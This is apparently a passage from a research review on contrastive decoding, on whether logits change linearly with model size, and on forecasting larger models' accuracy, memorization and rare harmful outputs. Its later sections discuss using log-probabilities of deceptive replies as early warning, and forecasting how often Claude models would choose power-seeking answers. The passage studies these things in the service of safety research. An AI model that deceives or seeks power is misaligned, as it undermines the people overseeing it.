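This score can be high for an implausible token and near zero for an obviously correct one. In one context, the large model gave the token *NetMessage* a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the difference in log-probability, 10.6 nats, was the highest of any token. For the second half of the word *unicorn*, both models gave a probability of about 0.99, so the score was almost zero. Li and colleagues solved both problems by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token under the large model. This excludes *NetMessage*, and after the first half of *unicorn* it leaves only the correct token.

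O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added an adjustable strength, β:

z_new(w) = (1 + β) × z_large(w) − β × z_small(w).

When β is zero, the large model's logits are unchanged. Suppose a token's logit, measured against a reference token, is 1 in the small model and 3 in the large one. With β at 0.5, the formula extends the straight line between them by adding half of that increase to the large model's logit, giving 4.

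### The imagined larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In their version, a temperature T divides the small model's logits:

z_CD(w) = z_large(w) − z_small(w) / T.

The theorem assumes that T is greater than 1 and that every token's logit follows a straight line, z(w) = a(w) + b(w) × s, where s is the logarithm of model size. The proof takes four steps:

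1. Substituting the line into the formula gives z_CD(w) = (1 − 1/T) × a(w) + b(w) × (s_large − s_small / T).
2. Taking out the factor (1 − 1/T) gives z_CD(w) = (1 − 1/T) × [a(w) + b(w) × s*], where s* = (T × s_large − s_small) / (T − 1).
3. The expression in square brackets is the height of the token's line at s*. Because s* is the same for every token, the brackets contain the logits of a single imagined model of that size.
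4. Multiplying logits by (1 − 1/T) is the same as dividing them by T / (T − 1). The result is therefore the imagined model's distribution at a temperature of T / (T − 1). Any temperature above 1 makes a distribution flatter.

Converting s* back from a logarithm gives

imagined size = large size × (large size / small size)^(1 / (T − 1)).

The arbitrary constant in each model's logits does not matter, because it shifts z_CD by the same amount for every token. The theorem therefore requires only that the differences between tokens' logits change linearly.

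Pythia 6.9B is 98.6 times as large as Pythia 70M. The table applies the formula to this pair.

| T | Imagined size | Temperature of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 billion | 1.11 |
| 4 | 32 billion | 1.33 |
| 2 | 680 billion | 2 |
| 4/3 | 6.6 quadrillion | 4 |

O'Brien and Lewis's formula gives the same imagined sizes when β = 1 / (T − 1), but it leaves the temperature at 1. They mostly used a β of 0.5 with Meta's LLaMA models of 65B and 1.5B parameters, which corresponds to an imagined model of about 430B parameters.

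The theorem does not cover the original contrastive decoding method, in which Li and colleagues set T to 1 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2. Suppose logits do move in straight lines. When T is 1, the starting heights a(w) cancel, so the method ranks tokens only by how steeply their logits rise. When T is 0.5, the result is minus the logits of an imagined model *smaller* than the small one. Human judges still found the text more coherent than ordinary samples, so contrastive decoding can help for reasons other than imitating a larger model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain the benefit of low temperatures in some creative writing.

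Extrapolation also magnifies seed noise. If the noise in the two models is independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the extrapolated logit is √((1 + β)² + β²) times that of a single model's logit. For the imagined 680B model, β is 1 and the factor is 2.2.

The change in temperature matters most for tokens to which both models give nearly all the probability. Suppose both give a token 99%, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The lines are flat, so the imagined model also gives it 99%. But with T at 2, the method outputs that distribution at a temperature of 2, which lowers the token's probability to 24%. Chang and colleagues call this weakness "obvious blindness" and attribute it to overly aggressive extrapolation. They plotted an example with the phrase *President of the United States Joe Biden*, where contrastive decoding gave the right tokens far less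 probability than the real Pythia models did. Temperature alone could cause much of the gap in cases like this.

It cannot change the order of the tokens, though. In another example, the answer *Bees* is obvious from the question, and both models favor it. *Invertebrates* has a very low logit in the small model and a moderate one in the large model, so the subtraction moves it ahead of *Bees*, an error that does come from the straight-line assumption.

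### What straight lines would imply

Even if every logit follows a straight line, log-probabilities do not, because each one also depends on all the other tokens' logits:

log p(w) = a(w) + b(w) × s − log Σ exp(a(u) + b(u) × s).

Differentiating with respect to s gives the rate at which the log-probability changes:

b(w) − B, where B = Σ p(u) × b(u).

B is the average slope of all the tokens' lines, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own line is steeper than this average and loses probability once the average overtakes it. Differentiating again gives

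−Σ p(u) × (b(u) − B)².

This is minus the variance of the slopes, so it is never positive. Every log-probability is therefore concave in the logarithm of size. It can rise at first as size increases, but once it starts to fall, it keeps falling.

In an invented example, three tokens have logits of 2, s and 2s − 4, with s measured from an arbitrary starting size.

| s | First token | Second token | Third token |
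|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The second token's logit rises steadily, but its probability peaks at s = 3 and then falls as the third token takes over. A reversal in log-probability is therefore evidence against straight-line logits only if it goes from falling to rising.

If logits move in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, a token's loss cannot stay level and then drop suddenly. The loss must be convex, so any decline is steepest at the smallest sizes and becomes gentler from there. This means that for three sizes equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, the middle log-probability must be at least the average of the other two. The invented token *seven* from the first section fails this test. Its last three log-probabilities are −5.70, −5.60 and −1.00,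 so the middle one should be at least −3.35. *Again* also fails, because its log-probability falls and then rises.

Some real tokens also seem to break the rule, such as the Pythia tokens for which Michaud and colleagues found a single sudden drop. Wang and colleagues' sigmoids break it too, since a sigmoid falls faster and faster until its halfway point. With one run per size, small violations are weak evidence. If two runs typically differ by 0.8 nats on a token, chance alone will move the middle value about 0.7 nats away from the average of its neighbors. A drop of several nats after a long plateau is much harder to explain by chance.

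Logits could still follow straight lines on either side of such a drop, with a break at the size where the model learns something new. Contrastive decoding would then work if both models were on the same side of the break, and go wrong if the break lay between them or just beyond the larger one.

The smoothness of the mean loss doesn't help settle whether logits move in straight lines. An average of convex curves is convex, and so is a power law with a floor when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The mean curve is therefore compatible with straight-line logits, but also with underlying stepwise curves, which straight-line logits would rule out.

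The straight lines must bend at large enough model sizes. Otherwise, the token with the steepest line in each context would end up with nearly all the probability, even where a writer could reasonably choose among many words. This could happen quickly. The log-probability of *NetMessage* rose by about 10.6 nats from the small model to the large one. If the log-probabilities of the plausible tokens stayed constant, two more steps of the same length would make *NetMessage* the most probable continuation.

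### Fitting curves to probabilities instead

Chang and colleagues proposed a replacement, asymptotic probability decoding, which estimates the probabilities of an infinitely large model. It uses the intermediate sizes in a family as well as the smallest and largest, and it fits a curve to each token's probability instead of its logit. For a token that loses probability with size, the curve is

p(s) = P + A × exp(−k × max(0, s − d)),

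where P is the probability at infinite size and A, k and d are positive constants. The curve is flat up to d and then decays towards P. Because s is the logarithm of size, the decaying part is a power law in size with a floor, the same form that fits the mean loss. For a token that gains probability, they fit the curve to 1 − p.

With these curves, a token's probability can stay level and then change quickly, but it cannot rise and then fall, which is almost the reverse of what straight-line logits allow.

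Running every model in the family for each new token would be expensive, so Chang and colleagues built the extrapolation into the smallest model:

1. They recorded the probabilities that seven deduplicated Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, gave to likely next tokens in a sample of Wikipedia.
2. They combined the 6.9B model with a trainable copy of the 70M model, using the contrastive decoding formula, and treated the result as P.
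3. A small neural network took P and the recorded probabilities and chose values for A, k and d.
4. They trained the 70M copy and the small network together until the curves passed close to the recorded probabilities. A penalty kept the copy's logits from moving too far from the original's.

After training, generating text requires only the 6.9B model and the altered 70M model. The paper also tests a more direct version, which runs all seven models on each context and fits the curves during generation.

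The table gives results for LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | LAMBADA perplexity | CommonsenseQA perplexity | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B alone | 2.264 | 8.380 | 65.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 2.237 | 6.176 | 67.1% |
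| Asymptotic probability decoding | 2.132 | 5.882 | 68.5% |
| Direct curve-fitting | 2.281 | 8.245 | 66.0% |
| Pythia 12B alone | 2.188 | 8.140 | 66.0% |

On both tests, asymptotic probability decoding gave the right answer more probability than the real 12B model did. But Chang and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were among the model's top 20 tokens, rescaled the probabilities of those 20 and added 0.01 to each, so the reported figures are not ordinary perplexities. They also tried 19 strengths of contrast for each method and reported the best one on each test.

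The direct version, which comes closest to extrapolating each token's own size curve, improved the 6.9B model little or not at all. On LAMBADA it made the model slightly worse, even though Chang and colleagues blended the extrapolated probabilities with the model's own, using the weight that scored best. They suspect the individual curves are too noisy. Each fit has four free constants and only seven points. Training a small model across many contexts smooths out some of that noise, because the model has to give similar predictions in similar contexts.

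They also tested the method on generated text by counting the named people, places and other entities that did not appear in relevant Wikipedia pages. Fitting the exponential curve to logits instead of probabilities produced less factual text. This is some evidence for working with probabilities, but both versions used an exponential curve, so the comparison does not test whether a straight line fits the logits. It also does not measure how accurately either version predicts a larger model.

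Other results suggest that the exact shape of the curve matters little. A logistic curve and a simple polynomial worked about as well as the exponential, while a more flexible polynomial did worse. The method beat contrastive decoding even when Chang and colleagues trained it with only the 70M and 6.9B models. Two points cannot show the shape of a curve, so part of the improvement must come from the method's assumptions rather than from how probabilities change between sizes.

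The same group had already tried to extrapolate entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a 70M model to predict, from the context alone, how entropy falls as Pythia models get larger. They found that a larger model sometimes has higher entropy than a smaller one in the same context. Their predictions for the 6.9B model had a correlation of about 0.84 with its real entropies, and the correlations for exponential, logistic and polynomial curves differed by at most 0.002. But the 6.9B model was one of the models used in training, so this result tests the fit at a known size and doesn't show that the curves are accurate for larger models.

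### Comparisons with real larger models

A method can beat Pythia 12B without accurately predicting its probabilities. Asymptotic probability decoding tries to estimate the probabilities of an infinitely large model, so its results should differ from the 12B model's even if it works perfectly. A method could also give the right answer more probability for an unrelated reason, such as penalizing common words that the small model favors everywhere.

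The size of the improvement cannot distinguish these explanations. On CommonsenseQA, moving from Pythia 6.9B to 12B raises the average log-probability of the right answer by only 0.03 nats, while contrastive decoding raises it by 0.31. The imagined model may be far larger than 12B, which could explain the gap. If the gain continued at the same rate per doubling, a 680B Pythia would improve by about 0.24 nats, but no such model exists to test this.

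OPT offers a better check because the larger model sometimes had worse perplexity. On LAMBADA, perplexity fell from 2.388 for OPT 6.7B to 2.295 for OPT 13B, but applying contrastive decoding to the 6.7B model raised it to 2.412, and asymptotic probability decoding raised it to 2.396. On CommonsenseQA, perplexity was slightly higher for the 13B model than for the 6.7B model (9.308 against 9.117), but the two methods lowered it to 7.227 and 7.335. On both tests, both methods changed perplexity in the opposite direction from the actual increase in model size.

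Chang and colleagues suggest that differences in training, such as batch size, may explain OPT 13B's poor results. They also found that contrastive decoding improved the factuality of generated text much less for OPT than for Pythia, and concluded that the straight-line assumption fits OPT less well. This conclusion is plausible because the OPT training recipe varies so much between sizes. Even so, the CommonsenseQA answers clearly improved without a correct prediction of the next model.

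The table applies the theorem to O'Brien and Lewis's LLaMA results, with β at 0.5 and a 1.5B small model. In each row, the real model is smaller than the imagined one, so the contrasted model should score at least as high as the real one. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and all scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Large model | Imagined size | Large model alone | With contrast | Real larger model |
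|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 15B | 10.7 | 13.6 | 17.0 (13B) |
| GSM8K | 13B | 38B | 17.0 | 22.9 | 35.2 (30B) |
| GSM8K | 30B | 134B | 35.2 | 43.4 | 51.0 (65B) |
| CommonsenseQA | 7B | 15B | 40.0 | 37.3 | 60.4 (13B) |
| CommonsenseQA | 13B | 38B | 60.4 | 58.5 | 66.4 (30B) |
| CommonsenseQA | 30B | 134B | 66.4 | 62.8 | 77.5 (65B) |

On GSM8K, contrast recovers between about a third and a half of the real improvement. On CommonsenseQA, it lowers the score every time, although real LLaMA models improve with size. The middle row for each test is less reliable because Meta trained the 30B model on more text than the 13B one.

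Accuracy is also an indirect measure. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so one wrong early token could spoil an answer even if most of the predicted logits were accurate. But the shortfall is large, and other results in the study also conflict with exact straight lines. With the 65B model, raising β from 0.25 to 1 lowered the GSM8K score from 57.7 to 44.6, although the imagined model grew from about 170B to 2.8 trillion parameters. Subtracting the 7B model instead of the 1.5B one made the 65B model perform worse than it did alone. If the logits lay on straight lines, both small models would be on the same line and subtracting either should help.

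A rough check on Pythia gives more support for a straight line. The KL divergences that Kishino and colleagues estimated from whole texts act as squared distances between models. The four steps from 410M to 6.9B form a path 1.4 times as long as the direct distance. Seed noise accounts for much of the extra length. After subtracting it, using the two noise estimates from earlier, the path is between roughly 0% and 23% longer than the direct distance.

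Texts that gain more than average from one increase in model size tend to gain more than average from the next. Logits that move in a straight line could produce this pattern, but so could any other curve that all the texts share, because the check compares the direction of each change, not its pace. Each text also contains about 250 tokens, so sudden changes in a few of them could go unnoticed.

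Later work on extrapolating logits has mostly not examined model size. *DeLTa* (2025) fits straight lines to logits across the layers of one model and finds a good fit in the upper layers. *EpiCoDe* (2025) contrasts versions of one model at different stages and states that contrastive decoding still lacks a theoretical framework.

A direct test on Pythia would be simple and would not require access to logits, because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Under the straight-line assumption, this difference should follow a straight line against the logarithm of model size. Researchers could fit that line to the models from 70M to 1B and compare the predicted value at 12B with the real one, token by token. The wide gap between 1B and 12B would help, since the changes from 6.9B to 12B are small compared with seed noise. Under the same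 assumption, applying the existing contrastive formula to Pythia 6.9B and 70M with a β of 0.12 would correspond to a 12B model at a temperature of 1.

### How ranked logits fall off

Logits do follow a fairly straight line in another sense. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits in each context from highest to lowest and plotted them against the logarithm of rank. They found

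z(r) ≈ μ − α × log r,

where z(r) is the logit at rank r, μ sets the height of the line and α its steepness. They tested ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on ten books. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the line accounted for about 99% of the variation in every model. This is a line across ranks within one model, so it doesn't imply a straight line across model sizes.

A good fit is also less surprising than it seems, because sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit such a line equally well, as do the logits of an untrained Pythia model. Training changes the slope, α. Over the top 500 tokens in Pythia 1B, α rose from 0.20 before training to 1.62 at the end. The fit worsened early in training, accounting for only 81% of the variation at step 64, but had recovered by step 512.

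The slope changes little with model size. Its average ranges from 1.41 to 1.70 across the ten models, and it increased at five of the six steps to a larger model within a family. In Pythia, it rose from 1.649 at 410M to 1.695 at 1B. The line implies that, after the softmax, probability falls as rank to the power −α, where α is the slope. The tenth-ranked token would therefore have about 2.2% of the top token's probability in the smaller model and 2.0% in the larger one. The increases are small compared with the variation between books, and each family except GPT-2 has only two sizes.

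The ranked curve could keep this near-constant shape while individual logits move in straight lines over a limited range of model sizes, if some low-ranked tokens rise while some high-ranked ones fall. Over a wide enough range, lines with different slopes would spread further apart, and the ranked curve would have to steepen. GPT-2 shows little sign of this, since the curve's slope rises by only about 5% from 124M to 1.5B parameters.

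Sorting also discards which token each logit belongs to. If *red*, *blue* and *green* have logits of 3, 2 and 0 in one model and 0, 3 and 2 in the next, the ranked logits are identical even though every token's logit has changed. The ranked curve can therefore stay regular while the logits of individual tokens change erratically between sizes.

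## Can these trends forecast what a larger model will do?

Researchers can often forecast a larger model's average score on a test to within a few percentage points, but forecasts for single passages are much less reliable. The log-probability of the right answer helps forecast average scores, though it is not clearly better than the ordinary mean loss. There is far less evidence about forecasting dangerous behavior, where a reliable forecast would be most valuable.

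### A rising log-probability as a warning

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether log-probabilities could give early warning of dangerous behavior. Some feared a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that would leave developers no chance to practice controlling it. The argument for early warning started from the BIG-Bench tasks described earlier, where the right answer's log-probability improved smoothly while accuracy jumped. If dangerous behavior follows the same pattern, developers could measure the log-probability that small models give to, for example, a deceptive reply. A steady rise with model size would suggest that the behavior may eventually appear, but would not show when. Developers could then test countermeasures on models too weak to do harm.

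Critics pointed out that the evidence came only from tasks where accuracy had jumped. Log-probabilities may have risen just as smoothly on tasks where accuracy stayed flat. Suppose that log-probabilities rise on all 10 of the tasks where accuracy later jumps, and on 80 of the 90 where it never does. A task with rising log-probabilities then has an 11% chance of a jump, compared with 10% across all 100 tasks.

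A smooth curve also doesn't show where the behavior will begin. Defenders replied that this point depends on things researchers can study in advance, such as the length of the answer, the definition of success and how much the logits vary. Researchers could check by predicting the large models' results from the small models' before looking at them. Several later studies did this, but for ordinary abilities.

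Another problem is that larger models assign higher probability to coherent text of every kind, including wrong answers. Suppose that between two model sizes, the log-probability of a deceptive reply rises from −40 to −30 nats and that of an honest reply from −38 to −25. The deceptive reply is now 22,000 times as probable as before, but it has fallen from about 1/7 as probable as the honest reply to about 1/150. The difference between the two log-probabilities is therefore a better warning sign than either one alone, although it is noisier.

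Developers would also have to know which text to score. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but deception can take many forms, and a model that predicts a con artist's lines in a story is just predicting the story correctly. One suggestion was to test models under normal use, without prompts that invite bad behavior. Even then, a flat curve would not be very reassuring, because the wrong prompt can hide an ability. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench logic task, models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt. With a prompt that led them to write out their reasoning, accuracy rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

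These objections narrow the proposal's use. Developers have reason to worry if, under realistic prompts, a harmful reply keeps becoming more probable relative to a comparable harmless one as model size increases. However, the absence of such a trend is weak evidence of safety.

### From answer loss to accuracy

Developers have forecast ordinary abilities for several years. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly. For Llama 3, Meta predicted the log-probability of the right answer from training compute, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

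Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar method on eight multiple-choice tests:

1. They trained 16 small models, with four sizes from 190M to 1.3B parameters and four amounts of text for each size, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.
2. For each test, they fitted the loss on the right answer with the formula from the first section, which has separate terms for parameters and training tokens.
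3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models.
4. They put the parameter and token counts of two larger models into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.

The larger models were OLMo 2 7B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5 trillion. The largest small run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and 1/200 of the 13B model's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

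| Test | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

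The forecasts for the first four tests are within about 2 points, but those for the two ARC tests are 8 to 11 points too low. On ARC, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low an accuracy for any given loss, so both errors lowered the forecast. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss for the 13B model was 18.5% too low, yet the accuracy forecast was only 3.5 points off, so a decent forecast of accuracy doesn't guarantee a good forecast of log-probability.

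Bhagia and colleagues left two other tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of their main results because the small models did not improve monotonically on them. They also scored each option by its log-probability instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. In the letter format, models show no ability until they reach several billion parameters, so the small models' results would have been of little use for forecasting. The eight forecasts therefore cover cases where performance changes fairly regularly with model size.

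They suggest using noise to identify unreliable forecasts before training the large model. Across ten tests, including the two they left out, they measured how much the answer loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. This variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting the 7B model's loss to accuracy. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only 0.33.

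They also tried replacing the loss on the right answer with other quantities. For each quantity, the table shows the error in predicted accuracy as a percentage of the true accuracy, averaged over the eight tests.

| Quantity used to predict accuracy | Error at 7B | Error at 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Loss that also counts the wrong answers | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Mean loss on ordinary web text | 3.0% | 5.4% |
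| None (one formula from size and tokens to accuracy) | 6.8% | 7.1% |

Including the wrong answers, which also affect accuracy, improved the 7B forecasts on four tests but raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%. The quantity that included them fit the formula for parameters and tokens less well, and small errors in it produced larger errors in predicted accuracy. Mean loss on web text had the lowest average error, mostly because it did much better on ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer the loss on the right answer because it worked best on MMLU, the test they care about most. Eight tests and two target models are too few to make a strong case for either loss.

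### Predicting accuracy directly

Apple researchers make the case for skipping log-probability altogether in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fit accuracy to training compute with a two-parameter formula:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where C is compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If a certain increase in compute halves the left side from 1.2 to 0.6, Q rises from 30% to 55%. The same increase again halves it to 0.3, and Q reaches 74%. Over a wider range, the curve is S-shaped.

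The direct formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. Its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute had an average error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The paper attributes the difference to compounding errors in the two-step method.

However, this comparison seems to cover only five of the study's twelve tests. The direct formula's errors on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag average exactly the published 1.96%. Over all twelve tests, its errors average 4.7%, including 9.7% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

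The ladder study's one-step formula did slightly worse than its two-step method, but the study's setup differed from Apple's. The ladder formula had seven free parameters fitted to 16 models, while Apple's has two fitted to 48 compute budgets. The ladder forecasts also extended 80 to 200 times beyond the largest small run. A simple direct formula is probably better for a short extrapolation from many models, but neither study tests one over a long extrapolation.

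Apple's main formula also keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of model size. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 6.4% on held-out runs. The researchers discarded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from when every small model falls below that threshold, which is where log-probabilities were supposed to be most useful.

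### Using every token's probability

Average loss may be a poor predictor because averaging discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests this with a small neural network that forecasts a language model's accuracy on a given test. The network takes as input the probability the language model gives to each of 256,000 words of ordinary web text, and the language model's accuracy so far on that test. The network's training data came from public training runs of models with 90M to 1B parameters.

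Across 66 tests, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve based on mean loss. The standard curve had an advantage because it used the true future mean loss.

Past accuracy accounts for much of the improvement. On the ten tests with separate published results, adding all the probabilities reduces the average error only modestly, from 2.1 points to 1.8. With just the average probability at each checkpoint, the error is 2.8 points, worse than with no probabilities, so averaging seems to discard useful information.

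The network also needs the first 20% of a training run to forecast the rest, so a developer would have to pay for a fifth of a larger model's run before getting a forecast. It worked on Pythia models up to 12B, far larger than any in its own training data, but only with those models' own early accuracies.

### Forecasts from models that score near zero

The experiments described earlier in which van Adrichem and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help also provide a way to extrapolate from models that almost always fail. They tried three kinds of hint. One puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. The third adds a stronger model's logits to those of the model being tested:

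z = z_model + H × z_teacher.

The stronger model, or teacher, has the solution in its prompt. H is the hint level, and at zero the tested model works alone.

Because a hint acts much like extra training compute, one formula can describe both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the single-token fits. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is a minimum score for models too weak to make progress. A small model that scores near zero without hints still provides useful data at higher hint levels. Once the formula fits those results, setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without hints.

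In the Delphi family, the largest model solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems. The hinted forecast, which used the teacher's logits and models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, came within 3 points of that score. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced that error to 12 points.

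Repeated training runs made the hinted forecast more accurate. Across nine choices of which small models to include, its average error was 3.3 points with the repeated runs and 10.2 points with only the original run at each compute budget. Noise between runs can therefore cause large errors in a forecast, even one of an average over 256 problems.

The two kinds of hint that need no teacher also worked across several families. Their median error was 4.3 points on GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, compared with 21 for standard curves. For example, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32B model would get almost every AIME problem right. The model got 12% right, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points. But the main comparison left out cases where every model in a family already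 scored above zero, where standard curves should do best.

In the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues also directly tested whether log-probability reveals differences between models that almost always fail. For each of the two hard tests, they ranked seven models with very similar scores near zero by the log-probability the models gave to worked solutions. They compared this ranking with the models' true accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. τ was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam.

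This result is evidence against using log-probability as an early sign of ability. But the models came from different families, and their accuracies on AIME ranged only from 0.06% to 0.81%. Log-probability might predict ability better within one family, where the models share a tokenizer and training text.

Hints require a verified solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried hints on safety tests. For tasks with many steps, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as the hint and letting the model finish it. Doing this for deception would require examples of successful deception.

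### Which passages will a larger model memorize?

A forecast of average accuracy can be right even when many of the individual predictions behind it are wrong, because the errors cancel. Forecasting memorization is a stricter test. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave fully trained Pythia models the first 32 tokens of passages from their training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, choosing the most probable token at each step, reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

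They then used each smaller model's memorized passages to predict which passages the 12B model had memorized. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the 12B model had also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized passages that the smaller model had also memorized. The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of passages the smaller model memorized as a fraction of the number the 12B model memorized.

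| Model | Precision | Recall | Passages memorized, relative to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160M | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

The total number of memorized passages rises at every step, but the set of passages changes much more than the total does. From 6.9B to 12B, the model gains passages equal to about 20% of the 12B model's count and loses about 10%, so the total grows by about 10% of that count. More than one in nine of the passages that the 6.9B model had memorized were not reproduced by the 12B model.

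Exact matching exaggerates these reversals, because a passage no longer counts as a match if just one of its 32 tokens drops from most likely to a close second. Some of the reversals are probably also due to chance, since each model size was trained only once.

A developer worried about private information needs high recall, because a missed passage could later leak. The 1.4B model missed 45% of the passages that the 12B model memorized, so Biderman and colleagues advise against relying on small models for this. Partly trained versions of the 12B model also missed many of these passages. After 58% of its training, recall was 71%, lower than for the fully trained 6.9B model, which took about as much compute. Recall passed 90% only when training was 86% complete.

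These forecasts rely on a yes-or-no record of what the small model memorized. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) had more success with continuous measures in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, but on a different problem. They predicted which passages a model would memorize during fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new text. Before fine-tuning, they measured the model's loss on each passage, how much the loss varied between tokens, and how much a single training step would reduce it. They then trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run.

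The classifier for Pythia 1.4B scored a memorized passage higher than another passage from the same dataset at least 90% of the time on all six datasets. With only the loss and its variation as inputs, it did so between 87% and almost 100% of the time. The classifier was less useful for finding every memorized passage in some kinds of text. Checking the 1% of passages it rated riskiest caught 95% of the memorized ones in a web dataset, but only 7% in a collection of chatbot conversations.

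The classifier also worked on models of other sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, the share of passages memorized grew as a power of model size, with exponents from 0.39 to 0.83, so each doubling of model size raised the share by 31% to 78%. But the classifier became worse at separating memorized passages from others at 7B and 14B, and a fixed-length list of the riskiest passages covered a smaller share of all memorized passages.

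Borkar and colleagues measure the loss in the same model they plan to fine-tune, so their results don't establish that a small model's log-probabilities can predict a large model's memorization. Researchers could test this on Pythia by using the log-probability that the 1.4B model gives each passage to predict whether the 12B model memorized it. They could then compare the results with the existing predictions, which are based on whether the 1.4B model memorized the passage.

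### More queries to the same model

A rare failure may also appear simply because more people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) forecast this for individual Claude models. For each of a small number of prompts, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a specified harmful output, even if it never did so during testing. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger collection is to produce the harmful output.

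In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts gives the harmful output a log-probability of −16, and the most dangerous of 1,000 gives it −8. If this trend continues, the log-probability halves with every tenfold increase in prompts, reaching −4 at 10,000 and −2 at 100,000. At that point, the most dangerous prompt would produce the harmful output about 14% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, and were within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. They also gave a model many different system prompts and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking answer, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the 2022 proposal, this method uses the probability of a specified bad action to give warning before the model takes it. But the model stays the same throughout, so the accuracy of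 these forecasts is not evidence about what a larger model will do.

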